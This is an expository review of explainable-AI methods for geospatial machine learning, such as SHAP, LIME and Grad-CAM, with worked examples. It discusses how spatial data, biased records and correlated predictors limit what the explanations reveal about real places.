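# Explaining geospatial machine-learning models: what counts as an explanation and how spatial data change it

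## Geospatial models, spatial data and the main methods of explanation

Geospatial artificial intelligence (GeoAI) is machine learning applied to data tied to places on Earth. It is used to forecast weather, map land cover from satellite images, find slopes at risk of landslides and estimate house prices. The models often contain thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can work out from these why the estimated price of one house is higher than that of another across the street. Explainable AI (XAI) is the collective name for methods that try to explain why a model produces such results.

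The wish to explain AI systems goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, according to UCGIS's *Explainable AI Applications in GIS*, an entry in a reference work by a university consortium for geographic information science. Those programs ran on rules supplied by human specialists, so a specialist could follow them. *GeoShapley* (Li, 2023), a paper on measuring the effect of location in a model, dates the term XAI (explainable AI) to 2017 and credits it to DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Geographers took it up a little later. The literature review *Geospatial XAI* (Roussel and Böhm, 2023) found no relevant study from before 2020.

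People want explanations of these models for different reasons. Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, mentions accountability where a model affects health care, finance or disaster response, and the need to find and repair a model's faults. He adds that geographers have a reason of their own, since they have always wanted to know why things are where they are and an accurate prediction does not tell them.

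### What the models take in

The simplest input is a table with coordinates. Li's data on the 2020 US presidential election have one row for each of 3,108 counties, with a location and seven columns such as median household income and the share of residents with a degree. Analysts often fit such tables with decision trees. A tree splits the rows by yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above a certain level, and predicts one value for each final group. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the remaining errors of the earlier trees.

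Rasters and images, such as satellite pictures and maps of elevation or sea surface temperature, are grids of cells. The usual model for them is the convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the grid and records in "activation maps" where each filter's pattern occurs. Computer scientists designed most explanation methods for such networks with ordinary photographs in mind. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of explanation in remote sensing, lists several ways in which images of the Earth differ from these photographs. The camera looks down from above, and a single scene may cover thousands of square kilometres. Many sensors record infrared light or radar echoes, and radar images have their own shadows and speckle. The images also often show processes that scientists only partly understand. A highlighted region is therefore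 harder to check than it would be in a photograph of a cat, because few people can say which part of a radar scene should matter for soil moisture.

Networks, or graphs, consist of nodes and links, such as junctions joined by streets. A graph neural network computes the prediction for one node partly from the values at the nodes linked to it. *Explainable spatially explicit geospatial artificial intelligence in urban analytics* counts graph neural networks among the most popular methods in its field. Movement data can also be represented as graphs. In *Towards eXplainable AI for Mobility Data Science*, Jalali, Graser and Heistracher (2023) describe a plan to turn ship tracks into graphs and use them to detect vessels that illegally switch off their transmitters.

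An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent a place, pixel or image. Some models replace latitude and longitude with a long embedding because it lets them draw finer distinctions between places. However, no single number in the list has a real-world meaning, so Li argues that it makes sense to explain the joint contribution of the whole list.

### Autocorrelation, heterogeneity and areal units

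Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Its standard measure, Moran's I, multiplies each place's departure from the average by the departures of its neighbours:

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\;\frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of places, $x_i$ is the value at place $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average value. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all the weights.

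Suppose four cells in a row have temperatures of 10, 10, 20 and 20 degrees. The average is 15, so the departures from it are −5, −5, 5 and 5. The products for the three neighbouring pairs are 25, −25 and 25, which add up to 25. The formula counts each pair twice, so the double sum is 50 and $W$ is 6. The squared departures sum to 100, which gives $I = (4/6) \times (50/100) = 1/3$. If the same temperatures are in the order 10, 20, 10, 20, every product is −25 and the double sum is −150, so $I = (4/6) \times (-150/100) = -1$.

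Without any spatial pattern, the expected value of $I$ is $-1/(n-1)$ rather than zero. For four cells that is −1/3, the average of $I$ over all six possible orders of these temperatures. With thousands of places, the expected value is so close to zero that analysts can ignore the difference.

Spatial heterogeneity means that the relationship between variables varies from place to place. For example, an extra bedroom may add a lot to the price of a house in one district and almost nothing in the next, so a single coefficient for the whole city describes neither district accurately. Geographically weighted regression (GWR) instead fits separate coefficients at each location.

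The modifiable areal unit problem is that results depend on the size and boundaries of the areas used to report the data, such as census tracts, counties or grid cells. For example, merging a row of four cells with values 10, 20, 10 and 20 into two areas of two cells gives both areas an average of 15, which removes the variation. If the values are 10, 10, 20 and 20, the same merge gives averages of 10 and 20.

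### How researchers sort the methods

Höhl and colleagues use three distinctions that are common across the literature. One separates transparent models from explanations made after training. A linear regression is transparent because its coefficients fully describe what it does. Some neural networks also count as transparent because their designers built an explanation into the training. An explanation made after training comes from a separate procedure applied to the finished model. This is more convenient, since the analyst can choose the most accurate model and explain it later, but Höhl and colleagues warn that such an explanation only approximates what the model does, which limits its faithfulness.

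An explanation can cover a single prediction or the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Machine-learning papers call the first "local" and the second "global". Geographers already use "local" for nearby places, so "case-level" is a less ambiguous term for an explanation of one prediction. Analysts often average case-level results to get a global one. If a variable adds 5 to half the predictions and subtracts 5 from the rest, its average contribution is zero, even though it affects every prediction. To avoid this, analysts usually average the absolute values, which gives 5 but doesn't show whether the variable raised or lowered each prediction.

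The last distinction is whether a method needs access to the model's internals. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it only changes the inputs and measures the output. A model-specific method uses internal quantities that only certain kinds of model have.

| Method | When the explanation arises | What it covers | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and additive models, small trees | The model is the explanation | Whole model and each case | Only themselves |
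| Permutation importance | After training | Whole model | Any |
| Partial dependence | After training | Whole model | Any |
| LIME | After training | One case | Any |
| Shapley values | After training | One case; averages cover the whole model | Any, with faster versions for trees and neural networks |
| Gradient maps | After training | One case | Neural networks |
| Grad-CAM | After training | One case | Convolutional networks |
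| Prototypes | During training | Whole model and each case | Networks built for the purpose |
| Concept activation vectors | After training | Whole model, class by class | Neural networks |
| Concept bottlenecks | During training | Whole model and each case | Networks built for the purpose |

The form of the data narrows the choice of method further. Li associates importance scores and dependence plots with tables, Grad-CAM and related heat maps with images, and attention weights with text. In some networks, attention weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the input enters the next step. Models of movement data also use them, where Jalali and colleagues cite critics who find the weights hard for users to understand and unreliable when someone alters the input.

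### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one variable. The analyst first records the error of the fitted model on a set of data. Then he or she shuffles one column among the rows, leaves everything else alone, and records the error again:

$$\text{importance}_j = \text{error}(\text{column } j \text{ shuffled}) - \text{error}(\text{original data})$$

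Suppose a landslide model misclassifies 10 per cent of slopes, and 18 per cent after someone shuffles the column for steepness. Steepness then has an importance of 8 percentage points. Because the model is not retrained, this number measures how much this particular model relies on steepness. It does not measure how well another model might perform without it. Roussel and Böhm point out that a high score also does not show whether the variable raises or lowers predictions.

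Partial dependence supplies the direction. It draws a curve of the average prediction against the value of one variable:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\; x_{i,\text{other}})$$

To get one point of the curve for floor area, the analyst sets every house in the data to 50 square metres, keeps the other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. The next point comes from setting every house to 60 square metres, and so on.

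Setting one column by hand can create rows that could not exist, such as a mountain top with the temperature of a beach, and the model's output for such a row is a guess beyond its training data. Höhl and colleagues note that the method assumes the features are independent. For correlated features, they mention accumulated local effects as an alternative, a similar technique that works with values that occur together in the data. Averaging can also hide effects that differ between places. If proximity to a river raises prices in the north of a city and lowers them by as much in the south, where the river floods, the curve can be flat although the model uses proximity to the river throughout the city.

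### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate model around it. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. It starts from the case in question and makes many altered copies. For a table this means changing the values a little; for an image it means dividing the picture into patches of similar adjoining pixels and blanking out some of them at random. The complex model $f$ then predicts a result for every copy. The last step is to fit a simple model $g$, usually a linear regression, to those results, with more weight on the copies that resemble the original. In a common version, $g$ minimises

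$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ runs over the altered copies and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ is to the original case $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

The explanation depends on what counts as close to the case, and there is little guidance on how to decide. A narrow range makes the surrogate follow the model's small irregularities, while a wide one makes it average over behaviour unrelated to the case. Li notes that the surrogate may also fit well for one observation and badly for another, so an analyst who maps LIME coefficients and compares two counties may be comparing a good approximation with a poor one. LIME defines closeness by similarity of inputs, so two houses on opposite sides of a country can count as neighbours. A separate variant, GLIME, defines the neighbourhood by geography.

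### Shapley values

The Shapley value began as a solution to a problem in game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint result among players who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else is taking part. Applied to a model, the players are the input features and the result is the prediction. The value for player $j$ is

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}} \frac{s!\,(p-s-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

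where $M$ is the set of all $p$ players, $S$ is a group that does not include $j$, $s$ is the size of that group and $f(S)$ is the result that the group gets. The bracket is what $j$ adds on joining the group. The fraction is a weight, and the weights for any one player sum to 1.

Li works through a game with three players. These are the results for every possible group:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
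| Nobody | 0 |
| A | 5 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 100 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 120 |
| B and C | 140 |
| A, B and C | 150 |

Player A adds 5 to an empty group. On joining B, A lowers the result from 10 to 5, a contribution of −5. On joining C, A adds 20, and on joining B and C together, 10. For three players the weights are 1/3 for an empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two:

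$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(10) = 7.5$$

The same steps for the others give

$$\varphi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(40) + \tfrac{1}{3}(30) = 20$$

$$\varphi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}(100) + \tfrac{1}{6}(115) + \tfrac{1}{6}(130) + \tfrac{1}{3}(145) = 122.5$$

The three values sum to 150, the result of the full group. The weights come from the orders in which the players can join the group. Three players can join in six orders, and A's value is the average of what A adds across all six. A joins first in two of the orders and last in two, so each of these cases has a weight of one third.

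Shapley values have four properties. They sum to the full result (usually called efficiency), players with identical contributions get identical values (symmetry), a player who never adds anything gets zero, and a player's value in two combined games is the sum of their values in each. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, but it settles only how to divide a result once the result for every group of players is known.

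For a trained model those results are not simply there to look up. A model that expects seven columns cannot predict from three. The usual solution is to fill the missing columns with values from a reference dataset and average the predictions. An analyst may use all the training data for this, a sample, or one typical row. The average prediction over the reference data becomes the starting point $\varphi_0$, and each prediction is the sum of that starting point and the attributions:

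$$\hat{y}_i = \varphi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\varphi_{ji}$$

An attribution therefore always describes a difference from the reference case. Filling in columns this way can also combine values that never occur together, as partial dependence can. Höhl and colleagues list feature independence among SHAP's assumptions and say that remote-sensing data often violate such assumptions.

The linear case makes all this concrete. Let the model be $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$, and let $\mu_k$ be the mean of feature $k$ in the reference data. When feature $j$ is missing, its term contributes $\beta_j\mu_j$ on average; when it is present, the term contributes $\beta_j x_j$. The difference is the same whichever other features are in the group. Since the weights sum to 1, the attribution is

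$$\varphi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

the coefficient times the difference between the value and the reference mean. Li's illustration is the model $y = 3 + 2X_1 + X_2$, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 4, so that each has a mean of 2. The average prediction is 9. For a case with $X_1 = 3$ and $X_2 = 1$ the prediction is 10, and the attributions are $2 \times (3-2) = 2$ and $1 \times (1-2) = -1$. They account for the step from 9 to 10. Notice that $X_2$ has a negative attribution although its coefficient is positive, simply because its value here is below the mean. A negative attribution for income in some county is no sign that income lowers the prediction in general.

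Computing the values exactly is slow, since every added feature doubles the number of groups; 15 features make 32,768. The SHAP software, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gets round this in several ways. Its general version, Kernel SHAP, borrows the procedure of LIME. It switches features on and off, records the predictions and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the Shapley values. A group of $s$ features out of $p$ gets the weight

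$$w_s = \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{s}\,s\,(p-s)}$$

With ten features, a group of one gets 70 times the weight of a group of five, because a single feature's effect is clearest in very small and very large groups. Tree SHAP is a faster version for tree models, and Deep SHAP is a faster version for neural networks.

Coordinates fit poorly into this scheme because latitude and longitude are two columns that together describe one location, so dividing the credit between them has little meaning. GeoShapley treats them as one player.

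### Heat maps

When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and an explanation naturally takes the form of a heat map that assigns an attribution to every pixel or grid cell. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, such as how fast the score for "forest" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the coefficient $\beta_j$, whatever the pixel's value. Integrated gradients refines this method by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. For a linear model, it gives the coefficient times the difference from the baseline, which is the Shapley result again.

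Grad-CAM works further inside the network. It uses the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, $A_1$ to $A_K$, and combines them into one map for a class $c$:

$$S_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k A_k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the network's score for the class and $N$ is the number of cells in each activation map. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the score, averaged over all cells of map $k$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only evidence for the class remains. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations of 4 and 5 gets $2 - 1 = 1$. A cell with activations of 1 and 5 gets $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which ReLU sets to zero.

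The program must then enlarge the result to the size of the original image, and Höhl and colleagues warn that this step reduces precision. For example, if a network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a map of 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. At a ground resolution of 10 metres, that is a square 320 metres on each side, larger than most of the buildings and fields a user might want to highlight.

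In occlusion, the analyst slides a blank patch over the image and records how far the score falls at each position. The method doesn't use the inside of the network, so it works with any model. It needs one prediction for every position, and the result depends on the size of the patch and what fills it.

### Prototypes and concepts

Some explanations rely on comparisons instead of scores for each input. A prototype network learns a set of typical image parts during training and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. The prototypes that the image most resembles explain that prediction, and the full set describes the whole model. A counterfactual explanation compares the input with a version changed just enough to alter the result. Jalali and colleagues give the example of changing a ship's speed or route in the data to see when the predicted destination changes.

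Concept methods explain predictions in terms of named concepts instead of pixels. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) takes a user's examples of a concept, finds the matching direction in the network's internal representation, and measures how much that direction affects the prediction of each class. A concept bottleneck makes the network predict the named concepts first, then derive its answer from those alone. Levering and colleagues used a bottleneck of land-cover classes to explain predictions of how beautiful people find a landscape.

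### What the reviews counted

Roussel and Böhm searched Google Scholar in March 2023 and kept 30 studies, more than half of them on natural subjects such as landslides, wildfires and air pollution. SHAP was by far the most common method, and the models most often explained were boosted trees, neural networks and other tree-based models. All of the studies used geospatial data, but not all of them mapped their explanations.

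The survey by Höhl and colleagues is larger and more systematic. They searched three databases for work published between January 2017 and October 2023, found 964 different papers, kept 147 after reading, and added 60 from their own collections. At least 94 of these papers used LIME, SHAP or a closely related method. Seventy-two used gradients or other signals passed back through a network, mostly in the Grad-CAM family, and 56 used permutation importance, occlusion or another method that alters the input. Thirty-five used attention weights or similar views of a network's internal representation, and only 15 relied on models that are interpretable by design.

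Habit seems to explain part of this pattern. More than 65 per cent of the papers in the LIME and SHAP group used no other kind of method, and Höhl and colleagues found many papers that did not justify their choice. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison of heat-map methods, reports a similar pattern in the classification of satellite scenes, where most studies use methods designed for photographs. Some methods have been adapted to remote sensing, but Höhl and colleagues found no adaptations from before 2021, and most of those they found modify Grad-CAM or related methods.

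The two reviews seem to disagree about the goals of explanation, but they define "control" differently and cover different subjects. Of the 30 studies in Roussel and Böhm's review, 23 used explanations to discover something about the subject, seven to improve the model and six to make it understandable to end users, with some overlap. Roussel and Böhm call this last goal "control". Höhl and colleagues found that control was by far the most common aim, but they use the word for checking how a model works and whether it can be trusted. In their larger review, control is typical of established tasks such as land-cover mapping, and discovery is more frequent in studies of the atmosphere, vegetation and human settlement. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) divides the goals differently, into showing users that a model has learned something physically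 sensible, diagnosing the model, and gaining scientific insight.

Höhl and colleagues give examples of these aims. Rußwurm and Körner used gradients for control and found that two types of crop-mapping network ignored observations hidden by cloud. Beker and colleagues used Grad-CAM to improve a detector of volcanic ground movement that they had trained on simulated data. They found that it raised false alarms over patterns missing from the simulations, so they retrained it on mixed data that included those patterns. Few studies aim to justify a decision to the people it affects. One is by Campos-Taberner and colleagues, who argued that farmers' payments under European Union rules should be based on interpretable models.

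Both reviews found very little testing of the explanations themselves. Höhl and colleagues counted 15 studies with quantitative tests, about 7 per cent of their 207 papers. (The 2025 comparison gives their figure as 16.) Most of the others showed a few examples, often hand-picked, and judged them by eye. People tend to approve of explanations that match their expectations, so this is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Testing is rarest for the most popular methods. The review states that nobody had tested the LIME and SHAP group quantitatively, but one land-cover study it describes included LIME in such a test, so the statement can be true at most for SHAP.

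Tests with people are even rarer. Höhl and colleagues found one, by Paudel and colleagues, in which five crop-modelling experts scored the importance of features, compared their scores with SHAP's, and said how much they agreed with the explanations. Roussel and Böhm found six studies aimed at end users, none of which had tested its explanations on domain experts.

Research on explainable AI in general also rarely tests explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers 18,254 papers. Only 253 of them, or 1.4 per cent, contained terms that suggest such tests, and fewer than 1 per cent of all the papers had actually carried them out. The share in remote sensing is roughly as low, at one study in 207, or about half a per cent.

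The counts stop in 2023, and the use of these methods has kept growing. More recent work still relies on older accounts of the problem. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a narrative review of ethical and privacy risks, uses a 2023 article by Jin Xing and Renée Sieber for its survey of explanation methods and its example of what can go wrong.

### Xing and Sieber's list of differences

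Xing and Sieber have made the best-known case that general methods of explanation do not suit geographic data. *Integrating XAI and GeoAI* (Xing and Sieber, 2021) named four problems and illustrated them with a single land-use classifier. *Challenges of Using XAI for Geographic Data Analytics* (Xing and Sieber, 2021) extended the list to seven, nearly the same seven that Jalali and colleagues credit to the 2023 article. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (2026) has since made a related demand, that explanations show how proximity, topology (which things touch or contain which), autocorrelation and scale enter a prediction. One classifier is weak evidence for claims about a whole field, so the items below are best read as claims to be tested.

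1. Reference data: many methods need a neutral reference case, and geographic data seldom contain one.
2. Gradients: they become erratic in deep networks, and smoothing them blurs real boundaries, such as the edge between two land uses.
3. Scale: explanation methods distinguish the whole model from a part of the data, and have no place for resolution or extent on the ground.
4. Geometry and topology: networks cut images into tiles and coarsen them, and no explanation tool measures how far this distorts shapes and adjacency.
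5. Visualisation: the standard displays of explanation software are a poor fit for geography.
6. Meaning: a highlighted patch carries no label such as "runway" or "overpass", and the tools make no use of the geographic knowledge that could supply one.
7. Society: the methods leave out the social and ethical side of explaining decisions about places.

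## Explaining a model and explaining a place

A request to explain a prediction about a place can mean at least four things. To see how they differ, suppose a fitted model gives a steep slope beside a mountain road a landslide probability of 0.65, while its average prediction for the region is 0.20.

The owner of a house below the slope may ask why the model gave 0.65 here. Attributions explain the prediction by dividing its difference from the baseline, 0.45, among the inputs. Closeness to the road might contribute 0.25, steepness 0.15 and low elevation 0.05.

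The office that runs the model is more likely to ask which inputs the model relies on overall. The landslide study *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) measures this by averaging each input's absolute SHAP values across all individual predictions.

A geologist wants to know why a particular slope slides. The cause might be heavy rain soaking loose debris that lies on smooth rock, but the model may have no input variable for debris. *Landslide susceptibility in the Turkish northwesternmost sector* (2024) notes that inferring possible causes from spatial correlations typically requires knowledge of triggers and mechanisms.

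A planner may ask what would happen after a change, such as whether the slope would become more stable if the province moved the road. An analyst can enter a road distance of 2 kilometres in the table and read off the new prediction. This shows exactly how the model's prediction changes, but not whether the slope itself would become more stable.

Published studies often treat an explanation of a model as an explanation of the place it models. *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models for Landslide Susceptibility* (2024), which covers the Three Gorges reservoir area in China, found high SHAP values for elevation and slope in all its models and took this as evidence of the "fundamental role" of both in landslides. *Landslide Susceptibility Modeling by Interpretable Neural Network* (2022) uses the contributions of features in its network to calculate "causal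 rankings" of what drives landslides. We know from mechanics that steepness matters to landslides. SHAP values can't establish this, because they would look the same if steepness were only a good proxy for something else.

### The usual inference

Written out in full, the reasoning in such studies goes like this:

1. The model predicts well at places outside its training data.
2. The attribution is faithful to the model.
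3. What the model uses is what drives the phenomenon.
4. So the variable explains the pattern.

The model's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness to the model need separate evidence. To test accuracy, the analyst needs data that the model has not seen, preferably from distant places. Li adds that nobody should explain a model that performs poorly. To test faithfulness, the analyst can run the explanation method on a model whose workings are known and check whether the method recovers them.

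Neither kind of evidence justifies drawing conclusions about the phenomenon from the model. That requires knowing how the data were collected, as well as evidence about the place, such as field measurements of the mechanism, an experiment, or a comparison of sites that differ in only one respect.

Treating an explanation of a model as an explanation of a place is risky when features are correlated. Li points out that a random forest tends to spread importance over correlated features, whereas in a boosted model one of them may dominate. Two equally accurate models can therefore rank the features differently, and each ranking can be faithful to its model, but at most one can be the correct ranking of what causes landslides.

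### Paintings and portraits as predictors

Two experiments tested this step with predictors that could not cause the outcome being modelled. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, modelled where 509 European species live. Models of this kind normally use climate and terrain. The researchers built a second set from paintings, laying each one over the map as if it were a layer of environmental data.

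*A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (Yanco, McDevitt and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the workflow, which used 20 paintings, including John Singer Sargent's *Blonde Model*, and 20 real variables. Both sets of models were evaluated on the same two measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher value to a random place where the species occurs than to a random place from the comparison set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true skill statistic is the share of presences the model gets right plus the share of absences it gets right, minus 1.

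Most of the painting models counted as good by these scores, and some scored higher than the models with real variables. For the land snail *Candidula unifasciata*, the painting models scored higher when the researchers split the records at random into training and test data. On average, the scores distinguished the two kinds of model better when the split tested whether a model transfers to other areas. Even then, Fourcade and colleagues advise great caution in interpreting them.

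Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019) did something similar with photographs of soil scientists in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*. They took a 200 by 200 kilometre piece of an existing map of topsoil organic carbon and cut it to the outline of the supercontinent Pangaea. As predictors, they used 41 portraits, each converted to a single layer of brightness and stretched over the same area. They trained a random forest on 500 random points and tested it on 1,000 others.

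The concordance correlation coefficient was 0.65 on the training points and 0.67 on the test points. It is 1 when predictions equal the true values and falls with both scatter and bias. The typical error on the test points was 19.77 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil, with almost no bias. Wadoux and colleagues describe this accuracy as similar to that of existing soil maps.

The test was fairly easy, though. The "true" carbon values came from a map made with machine learning, so they lacked the noise of field measurements. The 500 training points also covered at most 40,000 square kilometres, so a test point was on average about 5 kilometres or less from the nearest training point.

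Behrens and Viscarra Rossel (2020), in *On the interpretability of predictors in spatial data science*, worked out why such models succeed. They replaced the pictures with computer-generated random surfaces and controlled how smooth these were. Smoothness can be measured as a range, the distance beyond which the values at two places are no longer related. The surfaces had ranges from a tenth of the soil property's own range to five times it. They used 100 surfaces at a time to predict zinc on a Dutch floodplain, silt in a German wine region and clay in a Brazilian sugarcane area. Accuracy rose with the range and reached its maximum when the surfaces were about as smooth as the soil property. They argue that photographs of finely textured fabric would not have worked.

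Together, the portraits' brightness values in effect indicate where a point is. Neighbouring points have similar brightness in all 41 portraits, and distant points seldom do, so the forest can group points with similar sets of values and average their carbon. Behrens and Viscarra Rossel describe the result as high predictive accuracy with zero descriptive accuracy.

Wadoux and colleagues also ranked the pictures they used as predictors by how much splitting on each one reduced the variance of soil carbon. The portrait of Alex McBratney, a soil scientist, came first with a score of 21,645, and that of Georges Matheron, a founder of geostatistics, came last with 4,775. There is no reason to doubt that the ranking shows what the random forest relies on, but it is useless as soil science because the portraits have nothing to do with the carbon in the ground.

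Real studies do not use portraits as predictors. They choose predictors with a plausible link to the subject, but the plausibility then comes from that choice, and the importance ranking adds little to it. Bui and colleagues argued in 2006 that if researchers can map soil over large areas with a decision tree, they have discovered knowledge about soil. Wadoux and colleagues reject this, arguing that an importance ranking can suggest a hypothesis, which someone must then test by experiment. Wadoux and McBratney (2021), in *Hypotheses, machine learning and soil mapping*, complain that the hypotheses in current soil mapping are often ambiguous or undefined.

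### Landslides beside roads

The same failure occurs with sensible predictors. *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin* (Steger and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of shallow landslides in South Tyrol, a mountainous province of northern Italy. The model used accurate locations for 1,928 landslides and ordinary variables such as steepness, altitude and distance to the transport network. Its AUC was 0.87, and 0.86 in tests on separate areas. Its most influential variable was distance to streets and paths.

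Steger and colleagues judge that the link between landslides and distance to roads is very likely an effect of how the landslides were recorded. The inventory listed landslides to which the road service or the geological office had responded, so a slide that blocked a road got into the data and one in a remote valley usually did not. The model had therefore learned where officials record landslides as well as where they occur. Because cutting into a hillside for a road can destabilise the slope, a reader might take the link as evidence that roads had this effect.

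Testing on separate areas did not reveal the problem, because landslides far from infrastructure were under-recorded there too. The researchers tried to remove the bias by neutralising the variables that described it, but the AUC fell to 0.59, not much better than guessing, and they called the attempt unsuccessful. Some variables, such as altitude, reflected both the record-keeping and the real risk, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the bias from the risk.

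For the slope at the start of this section, an attribution of 0.25 for closeness to the road fits both explanations. Yanco and colleagues call this a degenerate relationship, in which several processes produce the same pattern. They recommend simulating the competing processes before collecting any data. In their example, simulated animals settle at random, prefer one habitat, or prefer to live near other animals. When the habitat preference is weak or the attraction to neighbours is strong, it is often impossible to tell which rule the animals followed from the share in each habitat. Measuring how tightly the animals cluster or running an experiment with decoys would help. For landslides, the equivalent might be to search aerial photographs for slides far from any road.

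### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values raise a related problem, because there are two ways to treat the features that are missing from a group. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call them observational and interventional:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\text{other}})\bigr]$$

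Here $S$ is the group of known features. The observational version fills in the other features with values that usually accompany the known ones. The interventional version draws them from the whole reference dataset, regardless of the known values.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two features that translates easily to slopes. Half the slopes in a dataset are steep and forested, and the other half are neither. The model's output is 1 for a steep slope and 0 for any other, and it makes no use of forest. These are the results for each group of known features on a steep, forested slope:

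| Known features | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Steep | 1 | 1 |
| Forested | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational column, knowing that the slope is forested is enough to infer that it is steep. Forest therefore gets

$$\varphi_{\text{forest}}=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

and steepness gets the other quarter. In the interventional column forest gets zero and steepness gets 1/2. Janzing and colleagues regard credit for an unused feature as a plain mistake. The interventional method has its own drawback, since it asks the model about steep slopes without forest, and the data contain none.

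Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they ran an experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as one would want from an explanation that is true to the model.

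The second experiment was about discovery. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of the measurements for 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional values, because the observational values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Switching to an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, improved the interventional ranking too. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

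An explanation can be "true to the data" without being true to the world. In the gene experiment, the researchers built the response from genes in the dataset, so the data contained the causes. In South Tyrol, the records are biased. Observational values would shift some of the credit for road distance to correlated variables such as altitude, but they would not correct that bias.

### In what sense Shapley values are causal

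Janzing and colleagues go further and give the interventional values a causal interpretation. Their argument treats the model as a small physical system in which the inputs cause the output. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them by hand and leaves the rest as they were. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\text{other}})\bigr]$$

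The right-hand side is the interventional formula, so the values built from it measure real effects on $Y$, the output of the program. Janzing and colleagues formally separate an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and they state that their claim covers only those numbers. They therefore don't need to know how the features affect one another in reality.

Spatial analysts who meet the argument second-hand can easily miss its limit. Li, for instance, cites it in a passage on how the field might get beyond correlation to the "why" question. In the portrait example, brightening part of McBratney's picture can change the predicted carbon, and an interventional Shapley value can measure that effect correctly. The effect is causal in exactly the argument's sense, even though changing the picture does not change the soil.

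Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which the interventional values came much closer to the known contributions. This is weaker support than it looks, because they defined the known contribution as the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the interventional value itself.

Heskes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take into account causal relations among the features. Suppose a model's risk score equals soil moisture, which averages 20 over the region and 30 where it rains as much as here, and is 34 on this slope. The interventional method gives all 14 points above the regional average to moisture and none to rainfall, which the model does not use. If rain causes moisture, however, setting the rainfall also changes the expected moisture, so the causal method gives rainfall 5 points, half of the increase from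 20 to 30, and moisture the other 9. If rain and moisture only had a common cause, rainfall would again get none.

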